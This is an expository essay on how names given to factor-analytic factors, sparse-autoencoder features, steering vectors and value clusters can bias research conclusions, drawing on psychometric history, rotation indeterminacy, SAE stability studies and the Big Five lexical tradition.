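# How Naming Latent Dimensions Shapes Conclusions in Interpretability and Value Research

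## Factors, features, directions and value clusters, and the names they are given

A latent dimension is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a statistical or machine-learning method infers from how other measurements vary together. The method produces numbers, and people, and increasingly language models, then attach a label such as "Openness" or "deception feature" to say what the dimension stands for.

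A language model internally converts text into long lists of numbers. A feature that gets labelled a "deception feature" is also a list, of perhaps a few thousand numbers, with a record of which texts activated it and how strongly. Calling it a "deception feature" means saying that those texts have deception in common, and readers often take the label to mean also that the model uses the feature when it deceives someone. Either may be true, but a person or a program chose the label after looking at a sample of the texts, and another reader of the same sample might have chosen "secrecy" or "spy stories".

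The choice of label matters because researchers mostly reason from the label, since a person can't make sense of a list of several thousand numbers. This raises the questions of how the label biases what researchers find and which checks help to catch a bad one. Psychologists have argued over versions of both questions since the early twentieth century, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, took them up much later.

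### What gets a name, and when

Four kinds of object matter here, and they get their labels at different stages. The oldest is the factor. Revelle, in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, traces factor analysis back to 1904, when Charles Spearman saw that the correlations among tests of mental ability were regular enough to suggest one common factor behind them. What goes in is a table of scores, many people by many tests or questionnaire items. For a single factor the model is

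x = λθ + ε

where x is a person's score on one item, θ is the person's position on the factor, λ (the loading) is a number for how strongly the item goes with the factor, and ε is whatever is left over. Suppose two items have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, with all scores on a standard scale. If the factor is the only thing they share, their correlation should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Factor analysis is a search for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations in this way. (With more than one factor the analyst must also choose a rotation of the axes, which changes the loadings.) What comes out is a column of loadings for each factor. θ is still just θ.

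Researchers label a factor last, by reading the items with high loadings and choosing a word for them. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, the researchers considered only factors with at least four items loading above 0.30 and gave most weight to the items with the highest loadings. The first author proposed labels, and the final author reviewed them critically. The researchers meant the labels only as a convenience for presenting the results. Although this procedure is careful, the labels still depend on two people's judgment of what a handful of symptoms have in common.

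Sometimes one item in a factor does not fit with the others. *How to do (or not to do)… Measuring health worker motivation*, a guide to survey methods, describes a Tanzanian study in which three items, on drugs, supplies and equipment, formed an obvious "work environment" factor. Another factor combined four items about management and supervision at the health facility with one about relationships with local community leaders. The guide suggests that the health workers may have thought of community leaders and managers together, because both had a part in the committees that governed the facilities. If so, the workers' category differed slightly from the researchers' category of "management and supervision". Researchers could not have learned this from the loadings, so the guide recommends interviews or focus groups.

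A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something comparable to the inside of a language model. What goes in is the model's internal activity, one list of numbers for each small piece of text. The SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite every such list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant term,

activity ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the model's activity, each s is the strength of that direction on a given piece of text, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, consisting of a direction and a rule for how strongly it is active, and it has only an index number until it is labelled. A psychologist can read every item on a questionnaire, but a dictionary may have many thousands or even millions of entries, so most labels come from automatic labelling, in which a language model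 receives a sample of the texts that activate a feature and writes a phrase for it.

Researchers name a steering vector before they compute it. To make an "honesty vector", a researcher might collect instructions to answer truthfully and matching instructions to lie, record the model's internal activity on both sets, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a single direction. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while the model is writing changes the output and may make it more honest. The direction is named after the contrast the researcher intended, even if the two sets of examples also differ in other ways.

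Value clusters differ from the other three because they are built from words. A reader, usually another language model, goes through a model's conversations or its answers to set questions and writes down the values each reply expresses, such as "patient autonomy" or "thoroughness". An algorithm or a researcher then groups these phrases by meaning and gives each group a name, such as "prosocial values". Naming therefore happens twice, first for the values in each reply and then for each group. Some researchers instead sort the replies into an existing list of human values, so the names exist before the data do.

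### Construct validity, and four ways to go wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures what it is named for. For example, if a mathematics test is made up of wordy problems, the differences between pupils' marks may be quite consistent from week to week, but they could reflect reading ability rather than mathematical ability.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Until then, as Revelle recounts, psychologists had typically judged a test's validity by how well it predicted some outside criterion. Cronbach and Meehl were interested in qualities for which no such criterion exists, and they accepted many kinds of evidence, including correlations with other tests, stability over time and the effects of experiments. They also pointed out that the same result can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory.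 A questionnaire that gives the same score every day for a year might be a good measure of temperament but would be a poor measure of mood. The label therefore affects what counts as evidence for it, which is one reason to be careful about choosing it early.

Not everyone thinks the effort is worthwhile. Jane Loevinger defended constructs in 1957 with an example from the economist Jacob Marschak: someone who only wants to know how long an egg takes to boil can boil one or two, and leave chemistry to people who want to do new things. Revelle, who has come to distrust latent variables, replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice than years of studying chemistry. His reply has some merit, since an employer with a score that reliably predicts who will leave a job has little need to know what to call it. The name starts to matter when someone relies on the score in a situation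 where nobody has checked its predictions, because they then have little besides the name to go on.

The naming fallacy is the belief that a dimension is understood, or correctly identified, because it has a name. A doctor who calls a patient's inflamed skin "dermatitis" has only translated "inflamed skin" into Greek, but the patient may think the doctor has found the cause. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes a research habit with a similar effect, in which psychologists define a construct by naming the quantities that are supposed to represent it. This can lead to circular reasoning. If "verbal ability" means only a high score on the verbal test, it cannot explain that score.

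Reification is the further step of treating a statistical summary as a real thing that causes behaviour. Sports commentators do this when they blame a defeat on a team's "poor form", though form is a summary of how the team has been playing. Revelle sees the same mistake in talk of general factors of ability, personality and psychopathology. The psychologist Robert Hogan has compared believing in latent variables to believing in the Easter Bunny, and Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions", one way among others of organising a table of correlations.

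That is probably too harsh as a general rule. Mendel inferred hereditary factors from the ratios in which pea plants inherited their traits, decades before anyone could locate a gene. J. P. Guilford, who spent much of his career on factor analysis, complained in 1975 of "entirely too much blind faith" in the method. He still thought it could help find useful constructs, provided that psychological theory accompanied it and other experiments tested the result. Interpretability researchers are better placed to run such experiments than Guilford was, because they can delete a feature from a model's activity and watch what changes, which psychologists cannot do with a trait like extraversion.

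The remaining two errors are the jingle and jangle fallacies. In *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) credit the first to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures are different because their names differ, and Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement". Rudnev (2025), in *Naming measurement instruments*, illustrates both with food. Someone who buys almond milk thinking it is ordinary milk commits the jingle fallacy, and someone who orders aubergine and is surprised to get eggplant commits the jangle fallacy.

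Two widely used tests of "reading comprehension", in the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the Nelson Denny Reading Test, provide a real example of the jingle fallacy. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that their scores correlated at 0.21 in one investigation and 0.15 in another, so each test accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the other. The readers ranged from average to very skilled, and leaving out weak readers tends to shrink a correlation, so the tests may agree better in the general population. Even so, it would be rash to pool their results just because both are called tests of reading comprehension.

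Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate jangle with "grit" and "conscientiousness", since an item like "I finish whatever I begin" could belong to either. They also cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's database of tests, most of which researchers seldom use. That is too many for anyone to have compared more than a small fraction of them with one another. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that jangle gets most of the attention because ordinary statistics can detect it when two scales with different names correlate very highly. With jingle, the shared name removes the motive for comparing the scales. The same could easily happen with two SAE dictionaries that each contain a "deception feature".

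### Wishful mnemonics

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, ridiculed some of the field's bad habits, including McDermott's own. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title, explains as naming part of a program after what you would like it to do instead of what it does. In a passage quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, most of all the researcher. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

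SAE features practically have this remedy already, since each starts out as an index number. But nobody can search a million index numbers for the ones worth studying, so someone looking for features related to fraud needs words, even rough ones. However, McDermott's programmer could still end up believing the name of the main loop despite having written the code and being able to read it line by line, and someone labeling a feature has no source code to check.

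Mitchell also finds wishful mnemonics in the names of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. When programs exceeded the human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that computers were now better than people at reading and at understanding language. Language models have since become far more capable, but the inference was bad at the time because the tests covered narrow versions of these abilities and many allowed shortcuts. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Lipton and Steinhardt, cites a study by Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning of a "reading comprehension" task based on news passages. The study found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions. Only 2 percent required more than one sentence, and the rest were ambiguous or faulty.

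Lipton and Steinhardt call such names "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Lipton admits naming a technique "fear". The two think this language can be a source of ideas when authors qualify it properly, and they do not want to rid the literature of it. But they worry that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it.

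### Wrong, ill-fitting or over-read

A label can mislead in three ways, and "deception feature" will do as an example of each.

The name given to a dimension can be wrong. A feature that is active on quotation marks might be named "deception" because the sampled texts happened to be full of dialogue between liars. Wulff and Mata describe a milder case from psychology, in which two measures share the label "orderliness", but one has the item "I can never find anything" and the other has "I do unexpected things". The second item looks more like a sign of spontaneity.

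A name can also be too broad or too narrow. "Deception" is too broad if the feature is active on fraudulent emails but on no other kind of deceit, and too narrow if it is active on anything hidden, including surprise parties. Rudnev describes how psychological scales end up with names that are too broad. Researchers choose a construct at the start, drop items over several rounds of trials, and keep the name, even though sometimes only a side aspect of the original idea remains. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, a study of 459 personality scales, describe a trade-off between jingle and jangle, in which reducing one tends to increase the other. Jingle is a risk when one broad label for a group of related scales covers some that have little in common, while splitting the group under two narrower labels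 risks jangle because some nearly identical scales will get different labels.

A label can be accurate and still lead readers to infer more than anyone measured. Suppose a feature is active only on text about deception and is labelled accordingly. A model needs such a feature to summarise *Othello* or recognise a fraudulent email, so its activity is not in itself evidence that the model is deceiving anybody. Rewording the label would not help, because it is already accurate. Researchers would have to test directly whether the feature contributes to the model's own false statements, for instance by removing it and counting whether those statements become rarer.

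## Why the data do not settle the name

A researcher has to choose which dimension to name before choosing a word for it, and the same data usually allow many dimensions. For factor analysis, two lines of algebra prove this.

### Turning the axes

With several factors, the model becomes

x = Λθ + ε

where x, θ and ε are now lists, and Λ is a table of loadings with one row per item and one column per factor. Suppose the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and suppose the leftovers ε are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. The correlation between two items is still the product of their loadings, but now summed over the factors. The table ΛΛᵀ holds all these sums. Now multiply Λ by any rotation matrix T, which by definition satisfies TTᵀ = I:

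(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ
= ΛΛᵀ

The rotated loadings reproduce exactly the same correlations as the original loadings. Collecting more data on the same items can't help us choose a rotation, because every rotation will fit the new correlations equally well.

Suppose a questionnaire covers four traits, and an analyst finds the loadings in the middle column below. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives the loadings in the right column (the order of the factors is arbitrary).

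| Trait | Original loadings | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.14 |
| Outgoing | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.14 |
| Tidy | 0.7, −0.5 | 0.14, 0.85 |
| Punctual | 0.7, −0.5 | 0.14, 0.85 |

With the original loadings, "talkative" and "outgoing" should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.74. The rotated loadings give 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.14, also 0.74. "Talkative" and "tidy" should correlate at 0.24 either way.

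But the names would be different. In the original solution, all four traits load equally on one factor, which a psychologist might call "good character", and the other factor is a contrast, "outgoing rather than orderly". After rotation, the factors are two separate traits, "sociability" and "orderliness". A psychologist who believed in "good character" might look for one cause that makes people both friendlier and tidier, while a colleague with the rotated solution would have no particular reason to. Neither could refute the other with these four items. A rotation of 20 degrees would fit just as well, but I suspect few people would publish it because the loadings would be harder to put into words.

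### Scores that the items do not fix

Choosing a rotation still leaves people's positions on a factor partly open. Split the factor into two parts, θ = p + u, where p is the best prediction of θ from the items and u is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with every item. Let ρ be the multiple correlation of the factor with the items, meaning the correlation between θ and p. Then p has variance ρ² and u has variance 1 − ρ². Now flip the sign of the remainder to make a new set of scores, θ* = p − u. The new scores have the same variance as the old ones and the same correlation with every item, so they satisfy the model equally well. The correlation between the two sets is

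ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

For "sociability" in the example, ρ² is about 0.84, so two equally valid sets of scores can have a correlation as low as 0.68. If ρ² were 0.5, they could be uncorrelated. Longer questionnaires reduce the problem. With twenty items that each load 0.7 on a single factor, the lowest possible correlation is 0.90. But a psychologist who reads the items to find a name learns about p, and the remainder u could be almost anything the questionnaire did not measure.

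SAE features do not have this problem, because the SAE computes each feature's strength directly from the model's activity. The problem with SAE features is which ones the SAE finds in the first place.

### Different features from the same model

An SAE's axes can't be rotated freely, because training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero and most rotations would undo that. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether this leaves a single best dictionary. They trained two SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both SAEs had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

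Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the directions that detect features and once with the directions that rebuild the activity, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of features met this standard. In a larger dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even when nine training runs on Pythia produced nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

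Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One of the well-labeled features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865 out of 1, which measures how well a label lets a judge predict which texts activate a feature. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the other dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no such legal feature.

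How serious this instability is depends on the kind of SAE and on which features one cares about. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent of them. The features were more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the dictionaries were half the size and the test for a match was looser. Deleting unstable features also harmed the reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many because they were active less often. An older SAE design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activity less accurately.

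Gerasimov and colleagues also found something close to rotation. The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. To see whether this could happen by itself, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature that an SAE learned for the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, but when one does, its label describes just one of many possible sets of directions that could cover the same region.

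More training data helps only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its features strictly matched the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will converge as data accumulate, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that only one ideal dictionary exists, which is itself in doubt. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers report feature stability along with reconstruction quality.

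The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, which researchers choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse until the researchers removed similar features from the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the added features repeated information it already contained.

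Some of the repeated features were compounds of simpler features. Leask and colleagues explain why with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards using few active features, so it favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

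Leask and colleagues then trained a further SAE on the dictionary directions of an existing one, to break down its features. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So whether GPT-2 "has an Einstein feature" depends partly on how large a dictionary the researcher chose. They advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. That is reasonable for someone who wants to find or change a behaviour, but less helpful for someone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts.

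### Steering vectors and directions that do nothing

For steering vectors, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never single out one direction as the one that stands for a trait. Their proof concerns small changes. If a researcher adds a vector v at strength α to the model's activity, the scores that the model gives to possible next words shift by approximately

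αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each word's score changes with each number in the activity. Suppose some other direction v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would serve as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The algebra is correct, but it needs a nonzero v₀. One is guaranteed to exist only if the rank of J (the number of independent directions that affect the output) is smaller than d, the length of the activity list. Venkatesh and Kurapath's listed assumptions require only a rank of at least 1. They introduce the smaller rank in the proof, as something that is often true of large models. But J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so its rank could be as high as d. J also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ would have to have no effect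 on the output for any prompt.

Their evidence for a low rank is indirect. They recorded activity on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which it varied appreciably, finding between 57 and 139 depending on the model and layer, out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But activity recorded on 200 prompts cannot vary in more than 200 directions, whatever the model. And a direction in which activity seldom varies may still have a large effect when someone pushes the model along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activity varies most are also the ones that have an effect when pushed.

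They also tested five traits on the two models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors at right angles to v and used classifiers to compare how strongly the resulting texts and ordinary steered texts showed the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the threshold of 0.2 they had set for a negligible difference.

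Those random vectors had a length of 1, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v were ten units long, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and we would not expect the text to change much. An appendix has a fairer test, with random vectors as long as v. Adding these moved the next-word scores 54 to 105 percent as far as steering itself had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost any addition has no noticeable effect.

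Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a random vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with one. However, replacing v also removes its effect. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so the ratio should be about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. All five of Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

In another experiment, they computed a second vector for each trait from the direction in which activity on the contrasting prompts varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart, and the texts differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

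This would be striking if both vectors had made the text much more positive. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably worked, and they plot trait scores at several strengths, but they don't report how far the scores moved from those of unsteered text. The next-word scores did move, so the vectors had some effect, but if they barely changed the sentiment, any two of them would look equivalent. In a later test with different kinds of prompt, the difference between v and its altered version reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally make such a difference smaller.

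The experiments therefore leave the claim open. Even if it is true, it undermines a label less than rotation does. Adding an inert v₀ to an "honesty vector" v does not change the vector's effect on the output, so "honesty" describes that effect as well as before. But a researcher may also use the vector to measure how "honest" the model is, based on how far the model's activity lies along it. Activity can vary along v₀ even if nothing later in the network responds, and v and v + v₀ would then give different measurements.

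### Good names for random numbers

A dimension can seem to make sense by accident, as Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) showed in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*. They presented what looked like an ordinary study in which 50 employees rated their supervisors on 20 traits. A standard analysis gave nine factors, which accounted for 71 percent of the variance. They found the factors easy to name and could recall earlier studies that supported them. They named one factor "social leadership" because "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" had high loadings on it.

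The employees did not exist, and Armstrong and Soelberg had taken the ratings from a published table of random numbers. They attached the trait names before running the analysis, and they ran it only once, so they had not searched for a presentable result. Some of the factors were easy to name because they had only one trait with a loading above 0.5. This was true of three of the nine, including the one named "kindness" after the trait "kind". The others were probably easy to name mostly because almost any handful of personality words suggests some sort of person.

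Armstrong and Soelberg examined 46 published factor studies and found that 30 reported no check on whether the factors were reliable. They recommended splitting the sample and comparing the results, writing down the expected factors beforehand, or running the same analysis on random data to see how good results can look by chance.

Interpretability researchers have since applied the comparison with random data to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, the automatic labels scored about as well as labels for trained models.

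This case only partly resembles Armstrong and Soelberg's, because their factor names described nothing, while a label with a high detection score does predict which texts activate a feature. Even a network with random weights responds differently to different words, so a feature can be active on the word "Tuesday" and be correctly labeled "Tuesday". A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything about Tuesdays.

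*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related control, in which the language model is normal but part of the SAE stays at its random starting values throughout training. In one version, the random part was the dictionary of directions. The best of these partly random SAEs explained 12 to 13 percent less of the variance than fully trained ones. But they trailed by only about 1 to 5 percent on tests of whether a few features can identify a concept and whether editing features has the intended effect. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

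### Simple structure and replication

Factor analysts can choose among rotations by a rule called simple structure, which selects the axes on which each item loads strongly on few factors and close to zero on the rest. In the example with four traits, the rule selects "sociability" and "orderliness". If the analyst also allows the factors to correlate, the pattern becomes cleaner. "Talkative" and "outgoing" then load 0.86 on one factor and zero on the other, "tidy" and "punctual" do the reverse, and the two factors correlate at 0.32. But an analyst can explain that correlation with a more general factor, which could again be named "good character".

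Simple structure is a sensible preference because it produces descriptions that people can use and check, but the causes of behaviour may not be equally tidy. Sparsity serves a similar purpose in an SAE, and the blue square example shows that the simplest description of each case may not use the parts that the network uses.

Replication is a better defence against chance. If Armstrong and Soelberg had split their imaginary employees into two groups, the factors from each group would almost certainly not have matched. The same approach works on random language models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though the labels could still get high detection scores. Anyone worried about Heap and colleagues' result can therefore retrain the SAE and see which features reappear.

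Replication can't show which rotation to prefer. If a new sample produced the same correlations among the four traits, "good character" and "sociability" would both replicate perfectly. Similarly, an "Einstein" feature that appears in every large dictionary may still be missing from every small one.

### Neurons as natural axes

An analyst could avoid choosing axes by using those already built into the network. A language model contains layers of neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, passes that number through a fixed curve, and adds a fixed direction to the model's activity in proportion to the result. Because the curve applies to each neuron separately, rotating these axes would change the computation, whereas an analyst can rotate the axes of factors without changing anything observable.

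Interpretability researchers began by studying individual neurons but largely gave this up, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads the concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate the concepts.

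In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the original case for superposition. The essay attributes the confusing neurons in early image models to flawed model design and weak tools. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) have one main function and about 7 percent have two related functions. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an earlier model as interpretable by its most generous measure.

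Other researchers have reached compatible results with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

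*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, makes slightly more cautious claims. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and most neurons had a single dominant role. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated roles. Their descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron.

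In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so explaining one token would mean reading many labels, even if every label were right. The group had not yet tested the 90 percent estimate. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an old image model, in which neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. Cammarata might well attribute this to AlexNet's design, as with the other early image models.

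If the case for neurons holds up, it will remove much of researchers' freedom to choose axes, along with the dependence on an SAE's size and random start, but they will still have to choose the words. One of Cammarata's neurons is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so its name depends on how much of the weak activity the person naming it considers. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure also depends on this, and on what counts as one thing.

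Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems incoherent to someone looking at the prompts, because passwords and scripture have nothing in common, but it is plainly a "John" neuron to someone looking at the output. Its automatic label, which describes when the neuron is active, does not mention John.

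## The lexical hypothesis and disputes over personality factor names

The choice between two labels for the "John" neuron resembles a long-running disagreement among personality psychologists. Some name a factor after the words that load on it, while others name it after what people with high scores turn out to be like. The two methods give much the same answer for four of the Big Five factors but not for the fifth, which psychologists have given at least three names.

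### From the dictionary to five factors

The words come from dictionaries because of the lexical hypothesis, the claim that the differences between people that matter most have become words. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, divides it into two parts. The most distinctive and widespread characteristics tend to get single words, and the more important a characteristic is, the better a language tends to represent it. If that is true, a psychologist who wants a list of the important differences can begin with a dictionary instead of a theory. (Computer scientists sometimes use the term more loosely. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, take it to mean that stable differences leave measurable traces in everyday language.)

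Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made the best-known list of words for human traits in 1936. *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) recounts that they found 17,953 in an unabridged Webster's dictionary. They kept words for stable tendencies, such as "aggressive" and "sociable", and set aside temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and words with only a remote connection to personality ("lean"). This left 4,504 words, about a quarter of the total.

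Raymond Cattell reduced the list to a few dozen variables. When other researchers reanalysed them, only five factors proved replicable, according to *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*. In 1967 Warren Norman started again from a newer edition of the dictionary. *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) describes how the new list was shortened. Norman's team extracted 18,125 terms and kept roughly 2,800 as stable traits. Lewis Goldberg cut these to 1,710 by removing the rarest words and those that seemed least like dispositions, and later made a set of 540. Saucier and Goldberg eventually analysed the 435 most familiar adjectives, 2.4 percent of Norman's original 18,125.

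Researchers then collect ratings. For the 435 adjectives, Saucier and Goldberg had more than 500 people's descriptions of themselves and nearly 400 descriptions of other people. Some researchers first rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, because some people choose extreme numbers and others agree with almost everything. Researchers then run an ordinary factor analysis, for which they must choose how many factors to keep.

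The resulting factors are usually called Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability (or Neuroticism, when researchers score it in reverse) and Intellect or Openness to Experience. Psychologists also number them in this order, so they can call the fifth "Factor V" without choosing between its two names.

### Choosing the words and the number of factors

Allport and Odbert's decision to drop value judgements had a large effect on which factors researchers found. In 1987 Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller took 400 terms from a sample of dictionary pages and kept the moods and value judgements. They had 585 students rate themselves on the terms and found seven factors. Five corresponded roughly to the Big Five. The other two were Positive Valence, with words like "outstanding", and Negative Valence, with words like "evil" and "vicious".

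Saucier objected to the way they had sampled the dictionary. Many familiar words for people are bunched under prefixes like "self-" and "un-", so taking a few words from every section misses many of them and picks up rare ones like "rhadamanthine". To separate this problem from the effect of including value judgements, Saucier chose 500 of the most familiar English words for people and had 15 judges sort them into dispositions, states, social evaluations and physical appearance. Saucier then used 700 adults' ratings of themselves and 201 ratings of acquaintances.

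The disposition words gave a stable Big Five, and adding the states made no difference. But when Saucier included all the words, two more stable factors appeared, one for attractiveness and one much like Negative Valence. The same people had rated all the words, so the difference came entirely from which words were selected. The researcher decides before the analysis whether "evil" counts as a personality word, and the number of factors depends on that decision. A three-factor solution hardly changed with the selection.

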